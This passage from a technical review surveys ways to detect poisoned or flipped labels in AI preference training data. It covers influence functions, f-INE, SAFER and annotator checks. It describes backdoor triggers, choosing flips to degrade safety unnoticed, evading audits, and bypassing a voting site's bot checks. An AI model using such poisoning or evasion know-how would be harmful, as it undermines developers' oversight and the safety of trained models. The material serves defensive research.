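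influence of pair i = −(∇L)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on pair i, and ∇L is the gradient of the total loss on the trusted set. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse is used to estimate how the model would change if one pair had slightly more weight. A positive value means giving the pair more weight would increase the loss on the trusted set, which makes the pair suspicious.

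Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a language model, so Min and colleagues approximate it and compress each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 training pairs, preparing the gradients took about 11 hours, and calculating the scores then took 92 seconds.

They tested the method on 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. In one experiment they flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.2% to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. The trusted sets contained 2,629 pairs labelled in favour of concise answers and 171 labelled in favour of helpful answers without flattery.

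Influence functions had an AUROC of 0.80 for length bias and 0.711 for sycophancy. Detectors based on distance from the trusted pairs or on the reward model's uncertainty scored about 0.6. Min and colleagues also found that, at the same false-alarm rate, influence functions caught more of the flipped pairs than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the answers directly.

The method also found real labelling errors. People reviewed the 100 pairs in the original HH-RLHF data that the method rated most harmful using the length-focused trusted set. They judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 randomly chosen pairs.

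A trusted set of 50 pairs was enough, but the choice of pairs mattered. Using pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUROC for length bias to 0.620. A trusted set focused on concise answers worked better than a general one, so detection works best when the developer guesses what kind of bias to look for.

That is a serious limitation when the attack uses a backdoor. In a linear reward model, the influence formula becomes

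influence of pair i = −σ(−mᵢ) · gᵀ H⁻¹ vᵢ

where mᵢ is the pair's margin, vᵢ is the difference between its two answers' features, and g is a weighted sum of the same differences in the trusted set. If no trusted pair contains the trigger, g has no direct information about it. The factor σ(−mᵢ) also shrinks as the model learns a planted label, from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.007 at a margin of 5. A pair that has already done its damage can therefore receive a score close to zero.

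Influence scores can also change from one training run to the next, for example because the data arrives in a different order. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing distributions instead of single estimates. At many points during training, the method measures how closely a batch's gradient matches that of a test question, with and without the suspect example in the batch.

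The final score, μ, measures how easy it is to tell the two sets of measurements apart. It equals the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves that would be equally easy to tell apart. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses the difference 16% of the time when μ is 2.64 and 95% of the time when μ is zero.

Panda and colleagues added 50 instruction examples with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to a clean training set, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on it. Their method, f-INE, ranked more than 60% of these examples in the most influential fifth of the data. LESS, which averages gradient similarities, ranked 44% there, and a random ranking would place 20% there. f-INE ranked one negative story about Biden's childhood in its top 10%, but LESS did not rank it near the top because the story had a strong influence at only a few points in training.

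The auditors knew the target and used ten test questions about it. Without that knowledge, they would have had to test many possible subjects. The experiment also used instruction examples, which have one answer each, so it doesn't show how well f-INE would find planted preference pairs.

### Features inside the reward model

*SAFER* examines a reward model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The autoencoder had 16,384 features and used 64 at a time. The researchers selected the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers, and GPT-4o rated how relevant each was to safety. This left 32 features, including one for harmful or discriminatory content.

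The method then gives each preference pair a safety score. For each answer, it adds up the activity of the safe features, subtracts that of the unsafe ones and divides by the answer's length. The pair's score is the preferred answer's result minus the rejected answer's, so a very low score suggests that the label favours the less safe answer.

The researchers used about 102,000 safety pairs and measured the reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the safety result from 92.3 to 94.2 for a one-billion-parameter model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for a three-billion-parameter model. Removing random pairs made little difference.

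An attacker can use the same scores to choose which pairs to flip. Flipping the 5% of pairs with the highest scores lowered the smaller model's safety result to 71.8, while flipping 5% at random left it at 92.8. The targeted flips also slightly raised the model's result on ordinary chat, so a developer who watched only that result would have missed the attack.

The researchers did not test whether their scores could find planted flips, but the formula gives some reason to think they could. Swapping a pair's two answers reverses the sign of its score. So if the features stayed the same, the pairs flipped in this attack would move from the top of the ranking to the bottom, where the cleaning method would delete them.

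An auditor might have to extract the features from a reward model trained on the poisoned labels. A model could still recognise harmful content after learning to reward it, so an attack might distort these features less than the model's final scores, but this needs testing. An attacker could also flip labels on pairs with scores near zero, and an attack that promotes a brand might not affect safety features.

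Checks on the content of training data have a similar weakness. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Comparing the detectors

The table combines the published results with the limits that follow from each method's formula.

| Detector | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
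|---|---|---|---|
| Hölder-DPO's estimates | A model trained on the suspect labels | Random flips that contradict clear preferences | Flips that the model has learned to fit |
| RW-DPO's flags | A model trained on the suspect labels | Clear-cut flips in simulations; about 30% of random flips in a language model | Most random flips in a language model; probably learned backdoors |
| Spectral, gradient and high-loss filters | The poisoned model's representations, gradients or losses | Some attacks on image classifiers | Most of the poisoned pairs in DPO backdoors |
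| Low-loss filter | The poisoned model's losses | 60% of DPO poison chosen by margin | Most poison chosen at random or by gradient |
| Label tests on DINOv2 features | An independent model and mostly correct labels on similar examples | Most flips in label-only image attacks | Many flips chosen to evade the test; no results for preference pairs |
| Influence functions | A trusted set that matches the suspected problem | Many labels that favour length or flattery | Probably triggers that are absent from the trusted set |
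| f-INE | Test questions about the suspected target and access to the training run | Over 60% of biased instructions about Biden, in the top fifth of its ranking | Targets that the auditor doesn't suspect; no results for preference pairs |
| *SAFER*'s safety scores | A reward model and an autoencoder trained on its activity | Pairs whose removal improves safety results | Probably attacks unrelated to safety; no results for planted flips |

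## How can an auditor tell an attack from ordinary disagreement?

An auditor can't tell from the overall error rate whether somebody has planted wrong labels, because a successful attack can involve far fewer wrong labels than ordinary error produces. The pattern of the errors may be more informative, since planted labels may cluster around one annotator, topic, phrase or week, or all push the model in the same direction.

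Suppose honest annotators mislabel 25% of a dataset of 100,000 pairs, and an attacker flips 500 labels within a group of 600 similar pairs. The 25% is pessimistic, since agreement rates suggest 10–20%, but in *RLTHF* (2025) a trained model's predictions differed from 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF. Reversing those labels before DPO raised the resulting model's win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7%, so the reversals probably corrected more errors than they introduced.

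The attacker's 500 labels are all wrong, as are a quarter of the other 99,500, which brings the error rate to 25.4%. If trusted reviewers re-check 1,000 random pairs, they should expect about 254 errors, compared with 250 without the attack. The standard deviation of that count is about 14, so chance could easily produce a difference of four. Reviewers would have to re-check about 53,000 pairs before the gap reached two standard deviations.

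Reviewing 20 pairs from the right group would be enough to tell an attack from ordinary disagreement. About 525 of the group's 600 labels are wrong, so reviewers should find 17 or 18 errors in the sample. Honest mistakes at the normal 25% rate would produce about 5 errors on average, and 17 or more in only about three of every 100 million samples.

The hard part is finding the group of pairs the attacker targeted. If an auditor sorted the data into 167 groups of about 600 pairs and one of them matched the attacker's target, re-checking 20 pairs from each group would take about 3,300 reviews. Flagging every group with at least 15 errors among those 20 pairs would catch the attacked group 97% of the time. But if the auditor sorted by the wrong feature and the flipped pairs were spread evenly, each group would contain three of them and no group would stand out.

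The number of false alarms depends on how much error rates vary among honest groups. If every honest group had a 25% error rate, fewer than one audit in 1,000 would wrongly flag any of them. But on contested topics, annotators and reviewers might disagree half the time, and about one such group in 50 would reach 15 errors by chance.

### Where to look for the group

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that can group pairs by the direction of their effect. The tool subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's and uses a sparse autoencoder to break the difference into 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. Across seven datasets, these features achieved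 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

The tool is better suited to broad patterns than to small attacks. The rarest feature among the examples Movva and colleagues list appears in 4% of a dataset's pairs, while the 500 flips make up 0.5%. If all 500 flips fell on a feature present in 9% of the pairs, they would shift that feature's win rate by less than six percentage points. An auditor might notice this shift by comparing one month's labels with the next. The embeddings also cover only the answers, so the tool would miss a trigger in the prompt.

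Annotator records help most when the auditor breaks them down by topic. Suppose one person supplied 5,000 labels, including all 500 flips, and made honest mistakes on a quarter of the rest. Their overall error rate would be 32.5%, which would look like the work of a weak annotator rather than a hostile one. But almost every label they gave within the attacked group of prompts would be wrong. If five such annotators shared the flips equally, each one's overall error rate would be only 26.5%, and the auditor would have to notice that all five went wrong on the same kind of prompt.

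*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes looking for preferences that drift during a work session, jump on a particular date or change among many annotators at once. These checks are meant to detect the effects of stress and distressing material, and are still untested. An auditor would need to compare any jump with the dates of new instructions, new model versions and changes in a contractor's policies, since these can shift honest labels too.

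### Checks to build in before labelling

The checks proposed here start with records, because later checks depend on them. No published study appears to have tested the full sequence against planted preference labels. Developers should keep the raw labels from before any cleaning or majority vote, along with each label's date and annotator. If training produces reliability weights, developers should save them at several points during training, because a planted label's weight can fall and then recover as the model learns the attack. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps but less reliably identify annotators.

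The next check is to have several people label the same pairs. If 5% of annotators work for an attacker and three randomly chosen people label each pair, only about 0.7% of pairs will get two or more attackers. A lone attacker still has some influence because honest people make mistakes. If honest annotators err independently 25% of the time, one hostile vote raises the chance of a wrong majority from 16% to 44%. That is still below half, so the majority should be right on most of these pairs.

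*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) replaces a simple majority vote with a method that estimates the true labels and the annotators' reliabilities together, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The paper reports better results than standard training on inconsistent feedback. However, an attacker can label ordinary pairs honestly to earn a high reliability estimate, which then protects their hostile labels. Keeping the individual votes lets an auditor see how each annotator labeled a pair, as well as the combined score.

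Developers can also insert items with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these items should have clear answers and look like normal work. To find candidates, they pick the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, when they took the tenth of pairs with the highest certainty, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of them.

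Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 90 paid annotators. Those who answered every hidden question correctly also did better on the other pairs. The difference was larger than with obvious test items, such as an instruction to select the first answer. They recommend a few tens to a hundred questions, because annotators can exploit a test with too few.

These questions are much better at catching carelessness than a narrow attack. If a developer drew 100 test questions at random from the example dataset, there would be a 55% chance that none came from the attacked group. If only one did, the attacker's wrong answer would look like an isolated mistake. The developer would need to include several questions on each sensitive topic, and should not choose them with a reward model trained on the suspect labels.

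### Monitoring and paying annotators

Checking annotators individually takes a lot of work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many labels an expert must inspect to distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on some pairs. On three public datasets, the expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even in the best case, because many pairs had no clear winner. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would have to redo roughly a tenth to a half of that week's labels.

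They propose showing annotators some pairs twice. If an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, the chance that their two labels agree is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. With δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator agrees with their earlier label 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of pairs agrees 86% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15–20 repeats per annotator, but with 20 repeats the standard deviation of a careful annotator's agreement rate is about five percentage points. It takes about 100 repeats to reduce it to two points.

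A hostile annotator can do well on this test, because one who always prefers the harmful answer when a trigger appears will do so both times. If 2% of their labels are hostile and they are careful with the rest, they will agree with themselves 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than an honest colleague, so selecting for consistency could favour the attacker.

Payment schemes have a similar limitation. If annotators earn a fixed bonus for passing a quality threshold, many will do just enough to pass, so extra checks improve the scheme slowly. Liu and colleagues show that paying in proportion to measured quality approaches the ideal result faster. Once there are many checks, quadrupling them cuts the shortfall from the ideal to about a quarter of its previous size, compared with slightly under half for a fixed bonus. But this theory assumes that annotators want money and want to avoid effort.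 An attacker may be willing to work hard, and can collect the bonus for the 98% of labels that are honest.

Incentives can still help indirectly by reducing ordinary mistakes. If honest annotators erred 10% of the time instead of 25%, a lone attacker among three annotators would get the wrong answer through 19% of the time instead of 44%.

### Checks on the trained model

After training, an auditor should look at groups with uniformly high reliability weights as well as those with low ones. Under RE-PO with reliability fixed at 0.9, the wrong labels in the example group would end with weights above 0.99, and the 75 correct ones with weights of about 0.23. The auditor should treat these low weights as a sign of disagreement and ask trusted reviewers which side is right. Most groups with high weights will be easy to label, so the auditor should start with a small random sample from each. Researchers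 have yet to test this proposed check on planted preference pairs.

Another untested proposal is to train one model with plain DPO and another with a noise-tolerant method, then review the training pairs on which they prefer different answers. Comparing only the finished models could miss the attack, because both may have learned the attacker's preference. Comparing them earlier in training may work better. Some noise-tolerant methods learn a trigger more slowly than plain DPO, so for a time only the plain DPO model would prefer the answers that the hostile labels favor.

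The last check is to retrain without the suspect group, so that the new model's predictions for the group's pairs depend on the rest of the data. If that data favours the better answers, the flipped labels should get much lower reliability weights than before. A large drop in weights across a group would be a good reason to investigate it.

Removing random parts of the dataset would not have this effect. If an auditor split the data into ten random parts and left out one at a time, each model would still train on about 450 of the 500 hostile labels. The auditor has to remove the whole group at once, and should compare the result with that of removing an equally large random group.

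Two experiments give some evidence for this last step. Dey and Islam weakened image backdoors by deleting suspect images and retraining, and Movva and colleagues changed a reward model's behaviour by correcting a group of preference pairs. Neither tested planted preference labels. Even when an auditor can establish by retraining that a group of labels caused a behaviour, they cannot tell from the result why people chose those labels.

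### Could the group be honest?

All of these patterns can occur without an attacker. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. Voters often preferred toxic content to a refusal. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. An audit that searched for clusters of labels favouring harmful answers would flag LMArena's voters, although there is no sign that anyone coordinated them.

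A developer may still want to correct such a group's labels. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, the reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance. The correction didn't depend on the voters' motives, but it required deciding that the model shouldn't follow their preferences.

Ordinary errors can cluster by content too. Xu and colleagues' method assumes that they do, without assuming that anyone planted them. Shared working conditions can also cause this clustering, and they make agreement between annotators less informative. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within each group. Their labels are as informative as those of about 48 independent people. Hundreds of matching labels could reflect one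 contractor's instructions, so they are weak evidence of either a conspiracy or correct labelling.

Removing unusual annotators is not neutral either. In the harm ratings where Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering changed 18.6% of majority verdicts, the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. A developer who kept only those annotators would probably get a stricter model, even without intending to.

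Their more detailed simulation drew five annotators per prompt. Using only the consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The membership of a small panel therefore affects the verdict, but neither half is an established standard of truth. Inconsistency varied continuously across annotators rather than separating them into good and bad groups, and characteristics such as age, education and politics explained little of it.

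Whether a sincere minority label is an error depends on what the developer hired annotators to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, those who provide evidence, and those with authority to decide. OpenAI took the first approach with InstructGPT, and used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff when selecting annotators. Under that approach, a sincere label that contradicts the designers' judgement is a mistake. If annotators have authority to decide, the same label may be a legitimate vote.

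An auditor could separate a trigger attack from a sincere view by removing the suspected cue and asking both the original annotators and new ones to label the pairs again. Removing an irrelevant word should not change a sincere opinion about medical advice. Some inconsistency is normal, however. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared harm ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator rated the harm of one request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and an equivalent request at 0. A single reversal therefore proves little, but if nearly every label in a group reversed with the same cue, that would be hard to explain as sincere labeling.

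This proposed test would not help when the attack promotes a coherent opinion, such as support for a company or political cause, because the attackers' labels could exactly match those of sincere supporters. The auditor would then need evidence from outside the preference data, such as linked accounts, payments or shared instructions.

### Correcting a pattern without knowing the motive

Content-Aware Noise-Resilient Preference Optimization (CNRPO) reduces the influence of a known bias, whether accidental or deliberate. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) treats recorded preferences as a mixture of the intended preferences and one or more biases. The method needs a small example dataset for each bias, but not an estimate of how common each one is.

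CNRPO first uses a backdoor for a defensive purpose. It trains the model to show each bias when a special marker appears in the prompt, so the developer can turn the bias on and see which answer it favours. The main training stage then minimises

−log σ(γh − βh_ref + αh_bias)

The term h is the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability divided by the other answer's, computed with the model in training. The terms h_ref and h_bias are the same quantity computed with the reference model and with the model when the marker is in the prompt. The settings γ, β and α control the strength of each term. Training treats h_bias as a fixed number, and if there are several biases, the formula adds a term for each.

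A label that the bias can explain has less influence on training. Suppose the first two terms cancel. If the bias term is +2, because the biased model also favours the recorded answer, the label's gradient factor is 0.12γ. If the term is −2, the factor is 0.88γ. So when the developer is correcting a bias towards length, a preference for a short answer counts for more than a preference for a long one.

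Afzali and colleagues tested CNRPO on Llama-2-7B. In one experiment, 30% of the data favoured longer answers, and they used GPT-4 to measure how often each model beat its starting version. In another, they flipped safety labels and used a reward model to score how harmful the answers were, where lower was better.

| Method | Length bias: win rate | Length bias: average tokens | Harmfulness, 5% noise | Harmfulness, 15% noise |
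|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 | 3.51 | 3.67 |
| cDPO | 33.5% | 366 | 3.76 | 3.28 |
| rDPO | 57.0% | 450 | 3.38 | 3.96 |
| IPO | 45.2% | 372 | 3.34 | 3.57 |
| CNRPO | 48.9% | 363 | 2.54 | 2.94 |

rDPO had the highest win rate but also the longest answers, and its harmfulness score was worse than DPO's once the noise reached 15%. This fits the earlier finding that a correction for random errors can strengthen errors with a pattern. CNRPO produced the shortest and least harmful answers. It also had an advantage, since Afzali and colleagues gave it examples of the bias that the other methods didn't receive.

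An auditor could try using a suspect group as CNRPO's example dataset, though nobody appears to have tested this on a planted backdoor. The method can't detect an attack the auditor hasn't already found, and it would suppress a sincere minority view just as easily. It also starts by planting triggers in the model it will train, so the developer should check that the triggers no longer work after training.

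### What an informed attacker can still do

An attacker who knows about these checks can try to evade them by labeling honestly most of the time, spreading the hostile labels across people and weeks, and choosing subjects on which honest annotators already disagree. Each of these choices limits the attack or makes it harder to carry out. Developers can make evasion more difficult by assigning pairs to annotators at random and keeping the test questions and grouping methods secret.

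*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested a way to identify people trying to manipulate a model's ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site later renamed LMArena. The method compares each person's votes with those expected from honest users and flags patterns that honest voting would produce less than 1% of the time. In simulations, it caught manipulators who voted at random when their target model wasn't involved, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those votes.

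The researchers then simulated publishing a slightly altered ranking, which exposed the imitators because they copied its errors. Altering the ranking more made the imitators easier to catch but gave everyone else a less accurate ranking. Even a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of 10,000 honest participants, so a flag should lead to a review before anyone loses their job or their vote.

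Sites can also try to block automated voting. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports getting past Chatbot Arena's bot checks and submitting a vote by program. Requiring logins and limiting the number of votes per account makes manipulation more expensive, but an attacker with enough money could hire many real people whose other votes are honest. For this reason, the leaderboard study measured its detection methods by how many malicious votes an account could cast before being detected.
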